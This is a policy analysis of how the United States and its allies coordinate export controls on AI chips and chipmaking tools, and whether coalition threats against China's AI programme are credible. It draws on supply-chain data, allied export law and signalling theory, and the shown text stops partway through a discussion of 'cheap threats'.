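# Allied coordination of AI chip export controls and the credibility of threats against a rival's AI programme

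## What chip export controls are and when they amount to a threat

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a good, software, service or know-how abroad. Governments mainly control weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls on exports to China to cover the specialised chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have since restricted exports of some of those machines under their own laws.

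Researchers call the processing capacity of AI chips "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. At several steps of chip production, only one firm or a handful can do the work. This concentration makes the controls effective, but the firms answer to half a dozen governments, so the power to impose controls is divided among them.

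### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Chip production starts with design, and the leading designers are the American firms Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). American firms also dominate the market for chip design software, with a 96% share around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Lin doubts that design will remain a point of control, because software and intellectual property cross borders more easily than equipment does. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, but manufacturing their chips is a harder problem for it than designing them.

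Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, which builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The industry grades manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for processes of 10 nanometres and below, and South Korea's Samsung held the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC still makes the processors for all four American designers and also does the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

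That memory is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It stores data in stacks of chips beside the processor and supplies it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and that of the American firm Micron at 18%. The two South Korean firms therefore hold more than four fifths of the market. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. China was a large customer until recently. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, before new American controls closed the market.

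Every chip factory depends on machines that repeatedly lay a thin film on the wafer (deposition), print a pattern with light (lithography) and carve the pattern into the film (etching). Five companies make an estimated 80–85% of all chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASML is Dutch. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. The Netherlands has never let China buy them. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, can still produce chips close to the leading edge. Lin's figures, again from around 2021, break the tools down by country.

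| Tool | What it does | Main suppliers by country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns | Netherlands 100% |
| DUV immersion lithography | Prints patterns one generation coarser | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% |
| Resist processing | Coats wafers with the light-sensitive layer that lithography needs | Japan 96% |
| Plasma deposition | Lays down thin films | United States 91% |
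| Conductor etching | Carves conducting layers | United States 84%, Japan 16% |
| Dielectric etching | Carves insulating layers | Japan 60%, United States 36% |

Germany's leverage over the chip supply chain is less visible and comes from Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of the lenses, mirrors and other critical optics in ASML's machines. ASML warned in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to cease business without Zeiss.

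Installed chipmaking machines also need regular calibration, spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects limits on this servicing to have a more persistent effect than a ban on new equipment. Chinese factories can stock spare parts or hire third parties, but high-end machines contain precision components that are hard to maintain without the original supplier. A government can stop this servicing long after the machines have left the country.

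China is trying to end this dependence. In 2015, years before any broad controls, a state roadmap set targets of making DUV immersion machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable machine of either kind, and that Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their domestic market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found Chinese gains in six equipment segments between 2019 and 2024, including etching and deposition. Lithography remains the critical constraint, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*.

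### Denial and coercion

A government that controls part of this chain can use it for denial or coercion. Denial means withholding technology to limit what a rival can do, whatever the rival decides. It works if the rival ends up with less compute. Coercion means trying to change a rival's decision by threatening harm if it refuses a demand and promising restraint if it complies. It works only if the rival chooses differently, and in the best case for the sender (the state or coalition that makes the threat), the threat never has to be carried out.

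Coercion takes two forms. A deterrent threat aims to stop the target from doing something it has not yet done, such as invading a neighbour. The target complies by leaving things as they are, and it never has to admit that the threat influenced it. A compellent threat aims to make the target act, or stop something already under way, such as a military programme. To comply, the target has to give way visibly, and usually by a deadline. For this reason, Thomas Schelling, the economist who named compellence, thought it harder than deterrence.

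Either form needs four things. The demand must be clear enough for the target to know how to comply, and the harm must be something the target would rather avoid. The target must also believe that the sender would inflict the harm if the target refused, and that the sender would withhold or lift it if the target complied. This last promise, called the assurance, is often overlooked, but a target that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply.

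Some simple arithmetic shows how the parts depend on one another. Let H be the harm and C the cost to the target of doing what the sender asks. Let p be the chance that the sender inflicts the harm after a refusal, and r the chance that it withholds or lifts the harm after compliance. Refusing costs the target p × H on average, and complying costs it C + (1 − r) × H. A target that weighs only these costs will comply when

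C < (p + r − 1) × H.

Suppose that H is 100 and that p and r are both 0.9. The target will then accept any demand that would harm it by less than 80. If r falls to 0.2, the figure drops to 10, even though the threatened harm is just as large and just as likely to follow a refusal. If punishment is certain whether or not the target complies, the threat gives it no reason to comply. Governments do not calculate this precisely, and they care about pride and precedent as well as harm, but the formula is still a useful guide to where a threat can fail.

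Denial and coercion also call for conflicting policies. A government that wants to deny a rival chips does best to cut off the supply immediately, completely and permanently. To coerce the rival, it has to hold some restrictions back, because a government that has already cut off everything can only threaten to keep doing so. It also has to be willing to lift the restrictions it has imposed.

### A control without a demand

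The American controls of October 2022 were a policy of denial, according to the officials who wrote them. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had announced the change of policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He explained that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

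The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave a similar justification, saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The Bureau, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, therefore required licences for high-end chips, certain chipmaking tools and American citizens' work at advanced Chinese factories, and it told Chinese-owned factories to expect refusal. It also used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. As a result, TSMC could no longer make certain high-end chips for Chinese designers. The announcement did not name anything that Beijing could do to have the restrictions lifted.

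One remark from the time does sound like a condition. Asked when his review of China policy would end, Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau, answered "when the Chinese change their behavior", according to the transcript in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). But he did not say which behaviour he meant, so China could not know how to comply. Nor did he say what China would get in return, and at the same event he called the measures purely a matter of national security. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead makes an implied promise of relief even harder to believe, because it gives the government a reason to keep its controls however China behaves.

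A second rule, issued on the same day, shows that the United States knew how to write a conditional threat, though it did not write one for the chips themselves. American officials check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and they need the host government's cooperation to do it. Under the new policy, if that government stalled a check for 60 days, the Bureau would put the company concerned on its Unverified List. After a further 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The demand to allow the inspection is specific, the harm is known in advance, and the published timetable makes the intention easier to believe. There was also evidence for the assurance that companies could get off the Unverified List by complying. The Bureau removed nine entities that had met its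 requirements that day, while adding 31.

### Three ways in which controls can still threaten

Controls that began as denial can become part of a threat, most obviously through the prospect of further controls. Estevez said in 2022 that the United States was not finished, and there was plenty left to restrict. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five big toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 39% of those companies' revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A sender could threaten to stop that trade. But tightening becomes a threat to China only if the sender makes it depend on China's conduct, and the main American proposals do not. The Select Committee wants far broader bans on tool sales regardless of what China does. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, does contain a threat with a deadline, but it is aimed at allied governments that fail to match American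 rules.

A threat to tighten export controls gives the target time to reduce the harm. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict DUV immersion machines, but Dutch controls did not cover the older models until September 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled those models in the meantime, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts, and have since used them to make more advanced chips than the machines could normally print. A government that wants to coerce a rival has to announce the harm in advance, whereas one that wants only to deny it the technology would try to act without notice.

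An offer to relax existing controls works in the other direction, because the harm is already in place and the sender proposes to lift it in exchange for something. The target doesn't have to guess whether the sender will impose the controls, but it must believe that the sender will lift them if it complies, and that relief will not come anyway. A government that loosens a control to help its own exporters gives up something it might have traded. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) gives the example of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In Park's view, reported disagreements within the Trump administration over whether to keep selling the chip have created doubt about how credible the American effort is. China has less reason to offer anything in return for a concession that it may get by waiting.

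The last way is to hold a cut-off in reserve for a crisis, especially one over Taiwan. This is deterrence, and it depends on China continuing to need foreign supplies. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* argues that China's dependence on imported chips lets the United States and its allies cut off buyers who threaten international security, and that controls on chipmaking tools preserve this dependence by keeping China from making advanced chips itself. Denying China the tools therefore preserves the threat to withhold chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP similarly warns that if China could make both advanced chips and advanced tools at scale, the allies would lose two means of deterrence.

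The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it fits poorly with the policies its supporters favour. A ban on selling advanced chips to China leaves few chip sales to cut off in a crisis, and a full ban on chipmaking tools would likewise leave few tool sales. The allies could then threaten to withhold mostly servicing, spare parts and whatever trade they had left open. A war in Taiwan would probably halt TSMC's output whatever the allies decided, so a threat to withhold Taiwanese chips would add little to the loss China already had to expect. A threat to withhold Dutch, Japanese and American tools and servicing would add more, because these don't come from Taiwan.

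In all three cases the United States depends on other governments. Dutch and Japanese firms could supply many of the tools that American firms had stopped selling, which would reduce the harm. An allied government might refuse to join a cut-off, and China might reasonably expect it to refuse. Lifting the controls could also require several governments to act, or one government could lift its own early to regain trade. The question for the rest of this report is whether disagreement among the allies makes threats against China's AI programme less believable, and if so, whether it does this by affecting the size of the harm, the chance that the allies would inflict it, or the chance that they would end it once China complied.

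## How allied governments coordinate their controls

No treaty obliges the United States and its allies to control the same chips and chipmaking tools. Each government decides under its own law which exports need a licence and who gets one. Coordination means persuading several governments to write similar rules and apply them similarly. There is an international body for agreeing on common export controls, but its members have not been able to use it for most of the chip controls.

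### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western countries had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members keep a shared list of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. They agree to require a licence for everything on the list, but each member decides for itself whether to grant one. Members include the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as Russia, but not China.

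Every member must agree before an item is added to the Wassenaar control list. Members can usually add items only once a year, and the process can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), a survey for the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, keeping new technologies off the list. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls directed against any state or group of states, so it was never well suited to a policy aimed at China.

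The lithography entry covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. EUV machines meet the first test, but DUV immersion machines meet neither. Their light has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres, and the official formula for the smallest printable feature ignores multi-patterning, in which a factory exposes the same wafer several times to print finer lines. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, concluded that the list allowed the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines but not of less advanced ones, and that multi-patterning on older machines would struggle to be commercially competitive. Chinese firms have since used the technique to make advanced chips.

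Members may control more than the list requires. The allied controls on chipmaking tools less advanced than EUV all began as additional national controls of this kind, so they depend heavily on what each country's own law allows.

### The legal tools

The simplest control is a list of goods that need an export licence, whoever the buyer is. In October 2022 the United States listed 11 types of tool useful only for making advanced chips.

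Many other tools can make both old and advanced chips, and for these the United States used an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer intends to do with them. The exporter needed a licence only if the Chinese factory made chips beyond certain thresholds, such as processors of 16 nanometres or below. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could therefore keep buying general-purpose tools for its 28-nanometre factories but not for its 14-nanometre ones. An end-user control instead names the buyer, as the American Entity List does with Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. A services control applies to people and firms rather than goods. American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every machine and part is foreign.

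American export controls would normally bind only people and goods under American jurisdiction, but the foreign direct product rule extends them abroad. Without it, a South Korean firm shipping a South Korean machine to China would need only its own government's permission. Under the rule, the firm also needs an American licence if the machine is the direct product of American technology or software, or was made with equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024 the United States went further and claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip. It counts a chip as US-origin if American machines helped make it. Allen and Goldston observe that this covers effectively every chip on earth, so a single ordinary controller chip can bring a tool under American law.

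Without such a rule, a government's controls may merely move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls.

Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main allies as they stood in March 2025. None had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The table gives their findings for the other tools and includes later changes to the EU's and Taiwan's lists.

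| | Lists beyond Wassenaar | End users | End uses | Services and persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Entity List | Advanced chip production, among others | Support for advanced chip production in China |
| European Union | Yes, since November 2025 | None; needs sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction (WMD), some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, chipmaking tools since 2023 | None | As EU | As EU |
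| Germany | Yes, a national list | None | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | Yes, 23 types of tool in 2023, more since | List tied to WMD | WMD and some military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but unused by March 2025 | List tied to UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Yes, 12 categories of tool for China | Own list, with Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | WMD | None under export control law |

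The first column shows that the allies can restrict chipmaking tools if they choose to. Allen and Goldston conclude that missing legal powers cannot by themselves explain why allied controls are weaker than American ones. The other columns show where allied law is narrower than American law. For example, an American official can treat support for an advanced Chinese chip factory as a possible contribution to weapons of mass destruction, but the allies do not read their own rules that way.

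### How the powers differ from country to country

The European Union keeps a common control list that all its members must apply, but national authorities issue the licences, and a government may approve every application it receives. For years the list followed Wassenaar and the other international regimes, so Russia's veto in effect limited EU law as well. The European Commission eventually got round this by using its power under EU law to add items that reflect commitments member states have accepted. In May 2025 the member states accepted commitments that the regimes had not adopted by consensus. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the November 2025 update was the first to include such items.

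A second batch took effect on 20 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, it lowers the threshold for data-centre chips from 6,000 to 1,600 on a standard measure of peak computing power, if the chip also has high enough performance for its area. It also adds some deposition and cleaning tools, and equipment for making and inspecting the masks that EUV machines use. All member states must now require a licence for these items, whereas previously only those with a national rule did. The batch does not add immersion lithography machines.

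In 2023 the Netherlands used a different route, Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS had expected the Dutch to rely on Article 4, which covers items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and suggested that Washington had stressed China's nuclear weapons research partly to remind them of it. Article 9 did not require a link to such weapons. The resulting Dutch rule applies to exports to any country outside the EU, and officials assess each application separately. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, called the policy "country-neutral".

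Germany can also add items under national law. In July 2024 it listed equipment for inspecting wafers and for dry etching, which its officials told CSIS was meant to align with American controls. But Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the government was reluctant to act when American officials asked it to stop shipments of Carl Zeiss optical components to China. German officials also told CSIS that export controls apply in principle to every country, and that restrictions on a single country have to be imposed as sanctions.

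If the allies wanted to warn Beijing that supplies of chipmaking tools would stop in the event of an attack on Taiwan, the European part of that warning would depend either on EU sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state, or on how national officials chose to treat individual licence applications. Licensing decisions would be quicker, but governments would find it hard to announce them in advance under a policy that is officially neutral between countries.

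Japan controls exports under a 1949 foreign trade act, which allows it to restrict those that would obstruct international peace and security. Its ministers, like their Dutch counterparts, said in 2023 that the controls were not aimed at any particular country. In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor designs to its controls, and in January 2025 it announced controls on 21 more items and added 42 entities to its end-user list. That list covers buyers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, so Japan cannot list a company just for making advanced chips.

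South Korea was in a weaker position than Japan until recently, because its law let ministers control only items that the members of the international regimes had agreed on by consensus. This ruled out joining any smaller group. Parliament changed the law in August 2024 to allow controls that follow "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". By March 2025 the government had not used the new power for advanced chips or tools. A separate law, meant to protect Korean industry from theft and imitation, requires firms to get approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies".

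Taiwan belongs to none of the international regimes and bases its list of controlled goods on the EU's. Unlike the others, it names China in its export rules, requiring licences for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment sent there. It also restricts its citizens and companies through laws on investment, trade secrets and travel to the mainland, which partly serve the same purpose as the American rule on persons. Taiwan may also narrow its gap with the United States in extraterritorial reach. Just Security reports that a trade agreement between the two requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

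### From one Dutch licence to a three-country understanding

Allied coordination on China began with EUV machines. In 2019, ASML was about to sell one to a Chinese customer for the first time. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government hard, reportedly showing its leaders classified intelligence, and the Dutch blocked the sale at the last minute, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts. They let the export licence lapse, which required no public announcement. They also needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list.

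The controls of October 2022 were on a different scale. The United States consulted its allies on the design but imposed the rules alone. Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could before the controls arrived, and waiting for a joint agreement would have let them stockpile more. Moving first also showed the allies that the United States would accept losses for its own firms before asking them to do the same. The danger was backfilling, the replacement of lost American sales by Dutch and Japanese firms. CSIS, a think tank, judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American officials shared the concern, and one told reporters at the time that the controls would lose effectiveness unless other countries joined.

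The United States also treated allied companies more leniently from the start. It said it would generally refuse licence applications for Chinese-owned advanced factories, but would consider those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Shortly afterwards, it authorised South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to keep supplying their plants in China with American tools for one year.

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict their own exports. The three governments published nothing, and some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because some details were unsettled. People with knowledge of it confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict advanced lithography equipment and stop their firms from making sales that American firms had to give up. CSIS inferred the rest from the structure of the market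 and the American rules. It thought that components for lithography machines were probably included, and was less sure about expert advice.

The governments probably kept quiet about their agreement to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation. Secrecy suits a policy of denying China technology, but it weakens coercion, because China could learn what the allies had agreed only as each published its rules, and could not learn whether they had agreed on anything further.

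The delay before those rules took effect weakened them even as a way to deny China equipment. The Dutch and Japanese announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls on 23 types of tool applied only from July and the Dutch licensing rule only from September. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, against $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

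Licensing practice also differed. American officials generally start from a presumption of refusal, which turns a licence requirement into a ban. Japan reportedly chose not to adopt that presumption. The Dutch rule formally calls for case-by-case decisions, but it had much the same effect as a ban on the best DUV immersion machines. In January 2024, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML told investors it did not expect to receive licences to ship its NXT:2000 series and above to China that year.

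The Dutch and American governments took longer to align their controls on two of ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Dutch rule of 2023 left them out, but the United States restricted them later that year, using its jurisdiction over machines that contain American technology, so ASML needed American permission to ship some of them. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own list, which moved the licensing to The Hague and, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*, aligned its rules with the American ones. The change eased friction between the two governments and gave the Dutch the final decision on whether to approve exports of the machines.

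### Exemption as a reward for matching rules

The United States generalised that arrangement in December 2024. It added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. It exempted a list of countries from the widened rule, including Japan and the Netherlands, so Japanese and Dutch firms could continue to deal with their own licensing authorities.

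South Korea was not exempt because American officials had decided that it lacked equivalent controls. The new rules therefore covered South Korean tools and HBM even when they shipped directly from South Korea to China. HBM is South Korea's main contribution to the AI supply chain, so covering it was a substantial use of American law on an ally's exports. Allen and Goldston say South Korea could be exempted later if it adopts comparable controls.

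An exemption of this kind offers an ally control over its own exports in return for restricting them. The United States gives up jurisdiction over those exports, so its rule no longer applies to sales that the ally approves, and the restriction is only as strict as the ally's licensing. The MATCH Act would let the United States reclaim that jurisdiction from allies that miss a deadline to match its rules.

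### From country tiers to Pax Silica

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control access to AI chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Framework, which divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could import AI chips with few limits. The framework in effect barred the bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, from importing them. All other countries were in the middle tier, which had caps on how much computing power they could buy. The framework also required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

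The tiers were meant to reward alignment, but they split the European Union by placing many member states in the middle group. Two executive vice presidents of the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

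Its successor in spirit is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 with 11 signatory countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. It aims to build AI supply chains among trusted partners, from minerals to data centres. The Atlantic Council describes it as more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less concerned with restricting access to advanced AI. Members contribute what they have, such as Australian minerals, Japanese and South Korean manufacturing, or money from sovereign wealth funds.

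The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Membership gives them a forum to discuss export controls. But participation rests on a non-binding declaration and brings no legally binding restrictions, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Dutch trade minister signed up on the same trip to Washington when he lobbied against the MATCH Act. Membership does not even imply taking a side, since Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese AI initiative, according to a notice published by the British defence institute RUSI.

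Ten participants went slightly further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on a broad definition of sensitive technologies that includes equipment used to make AI hardware, and called protecting them "a shared endeavor". They also planned five working groups, including ones on supply chain cooperation and security. But the declaration contains no list of goods, no licensing standard and no promise to refuse exports. On enforcement, it reaffirms the importance of cooperating on the participants' "respective policies", which leaves each government's policy as it was. Japan and South Korea were among the signatories, but the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan were not.

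Pax Silica could still make later agreement easier, since officials who meet regularly can compare export-control lists and learn of each other's plans. But signing it is weak evidence that a government would join a cut-off in a crisis, because governments can sign without giving up any sales.

### What the rules still leave open

Allen and Goldston quote February 2023 testimony to the US Senate in which Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, identified the main gaps in the Dutch and Japanese controls. Neither country would restrict what its citizens did for advanced chip factories in China, name Chinese companies as the Entity List does, or have controls specific to the production of chipmaking tools in China. A Japanese supplier could therefore sell unlisted components to a Chinese toolmaker when an American competitor could not.

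Most of this remained true two years later. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip firms by name, as the United States does, though Taiwan became a significant exception that June when it listed Huawei and SMIC. Controls on a list of goods are also easy to get round if a permitted buyer can pass the goods on. The United States learned this when it barred sales of advanced chips to buyers with open ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales to ordinary companies. Shell companies kept buying for the military until the October 2022 rules covered all of China. The allies review applications case by case, so their systems depend on officials spotting such buyers.

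Servicing is the largest remaining gap, because it concerns machines that China already has. The Dutch government closed part of it in September 2024, when it confirmed that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for machines in China that are now under export restrictions, as Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China* reported. These include the two older immersion models the government had just added to its control list.

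The Dutch requirement covers only listed machines, so it leaves out the many older tools that still need no export licence. It applies most clearly to things that ASML sends, such as parts and software. An engineer's labour is harder to control because Dutch law restricts services only for certain weapons and military uses. American law, by contrast, covers an engineer's work directly whenever it supports advanced chip production in China. Japan, like the Netherlands, has no such rule, and its firms supply much of the equipment for etching and coating wafers.

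More than 300 ASML machines are now running in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the Dutch government wants to keep deciding on them case by case. It could refuse licences for parts and software without passing a new law, and CSIS points out that a Dutch decision to start from a presumption of refusal might never become public. China therefore knows that the Dutch could stop much of the servicing, but it cannot tell from the published rules when they would do so, or whether Japan would do the same.

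## What signalling theory says about threats made by coalitions

Officials in Beijing cannot tell from published export rules how far each allied government would go in a crisis, and every government has reasons to give a misleading answer if asked. Signalling theory is the study of what one side can learn from the other's words and actions in such a situation. Political scientists developed it mainly for threats of war, so its conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to export licences.

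### Why talk reveals so little

The target of a threat most wants to know the sender's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept the losses that carrying out the threat would bring. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war harms both sides and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce. One reason they fail to agree is that each leader knows things about his own country's strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. A leader who would never fight therefore has an incentive to make the same threat as one who would, so the target learns nothing from hearing it.

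Governments may be tempted to understate their resolve on export controls as well as exaggerate it. A government might falsely claim that it would stop its firms from servicing Chinese machines, if words alone could deter an attack on Taiwan. It might also deny a real intention to stop them, to avoid Chinese retaliation in the meantime. The Dutch and Japanese ministers who said in 2023 that their controls were not aimed at any particular country had this incentive to understate their resolve, whatever they privately intended.

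Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain, even one that both sides prefer to fighting. This is the problem of assurance, which has its own research literature.

In Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, a state can reveal its resolve through the size of its demand, even when making the demand carries no direct penalty. An adversary concludes from a larger demand that the state is more willing to fight for a better outcome, and from a compromise offer that it would probably concede more. This works only if credible high demands sometimes fail, since otherwise every state would make them. A coalition that settles on the smallest demand all its members can accept may therefore look less resolved than its most determined member.

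### Two ways to make a threat believable

A sender can make a threat more credible by taking a step whose expected losses would deter a sender who lacked the resolve to carry it out. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two such steps. Tying hands means setting up a penalty for backing down later, for instance by issuing a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. The sender loses nothing if nobody challenges the threat. Sinking costs means spending resources now, for instance on mobilising troops, that the sender cannot recover whatever happens next.

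American export controls contain examples of both tying hands and sinking costs. The 2022 timetable for companies whose government stalls an inspection ties the Bureau of Industry and Security's hands a little, because anyone can count the 60 days and see whether it acted. But the Bureau wrote the timetable and could rewrite it, so a law passed by Congress would be more binding. The United States also sank costs in October 2022 when it restricted its own toolmakers before any ally had agreed to follow, because those firms could not recover the lost sales if the policy failed.

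In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. Tying hands serves them better on average, because they lose nothing if the target gives way, whereas sunk costs are lost whatever the target does. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because the leader cannot easily retreat if the target stands firm. Fearon noted that the result about bluffing does not fit every real case.

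*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of cost that suit trade controls well. Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the target responds. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, and the sales that a country's firms lose each year under an export ban are similar. Because a government can end these losses by lifting the ban, the target has to judge whether the government will keep it in place. Reducible costs are incurred in advance, but the sender partly recovers them if it carries out the threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which was a burden at the time but would have made a war less costly. A government would incur a similar cost if it bought a reserve of minerals before threatening to cut off chipmaking tools, in case China withheld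 those minerals in return.

Quek tested all four with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to follow through. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Politicians seem to reason in a similar way. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found in a survey experiment that both of Fearon's signals affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve.

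The historical evidence supports the theory less well. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that the public penalty for backing down was crucial in any of them. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, found that mobilising forces makes compellent threats more effective, but probably because it shifts the local military balance rather than because of its political effects.

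Reiter (2025) goes further in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, arguing that states avoid tying their hands at all. They make flexible commitments because they want to be free to stay out of the wrong war. His evidence comes largely from the Cold War, but allied export policy fits his account well. The Dutch government insists on deciding licences case by case, and the San Francisco Declaration leaves each participant with its own policy. This flexibility is convenient for the governments but gives China little basis for predicting what they will do.

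A government that has publicly committed to a threat may still be able to back down. *Untying Hands* reports experiments in which the public penalised a government less for backing down when the other side made a counterthreat, offered reassurance or appealed to norms. The target of a coalition's threat can try this with several governments, and may need to succeed with only one if that government supplies something the others cannot.

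### Threats that cost the sender little

If states reveal resolve by making sacrifices, a threat that takes little sacrifice to make and carry out should reveal very little. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain makes this argument in her book *Cheap Threats*, which she summarises in *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016). She asks why weak states so often defy the United States, even though it always followed through on its compellent threats in the crises she studied, from 1945 to 2007. She argues that a volunteer army, private contractors, air power and deficit spending let the United States use force with little sacrifice from the American public. The target therefore believes that the United States will attack, but doubts that it cares enough to keep fighting, and expects to be left alone after some bombing.

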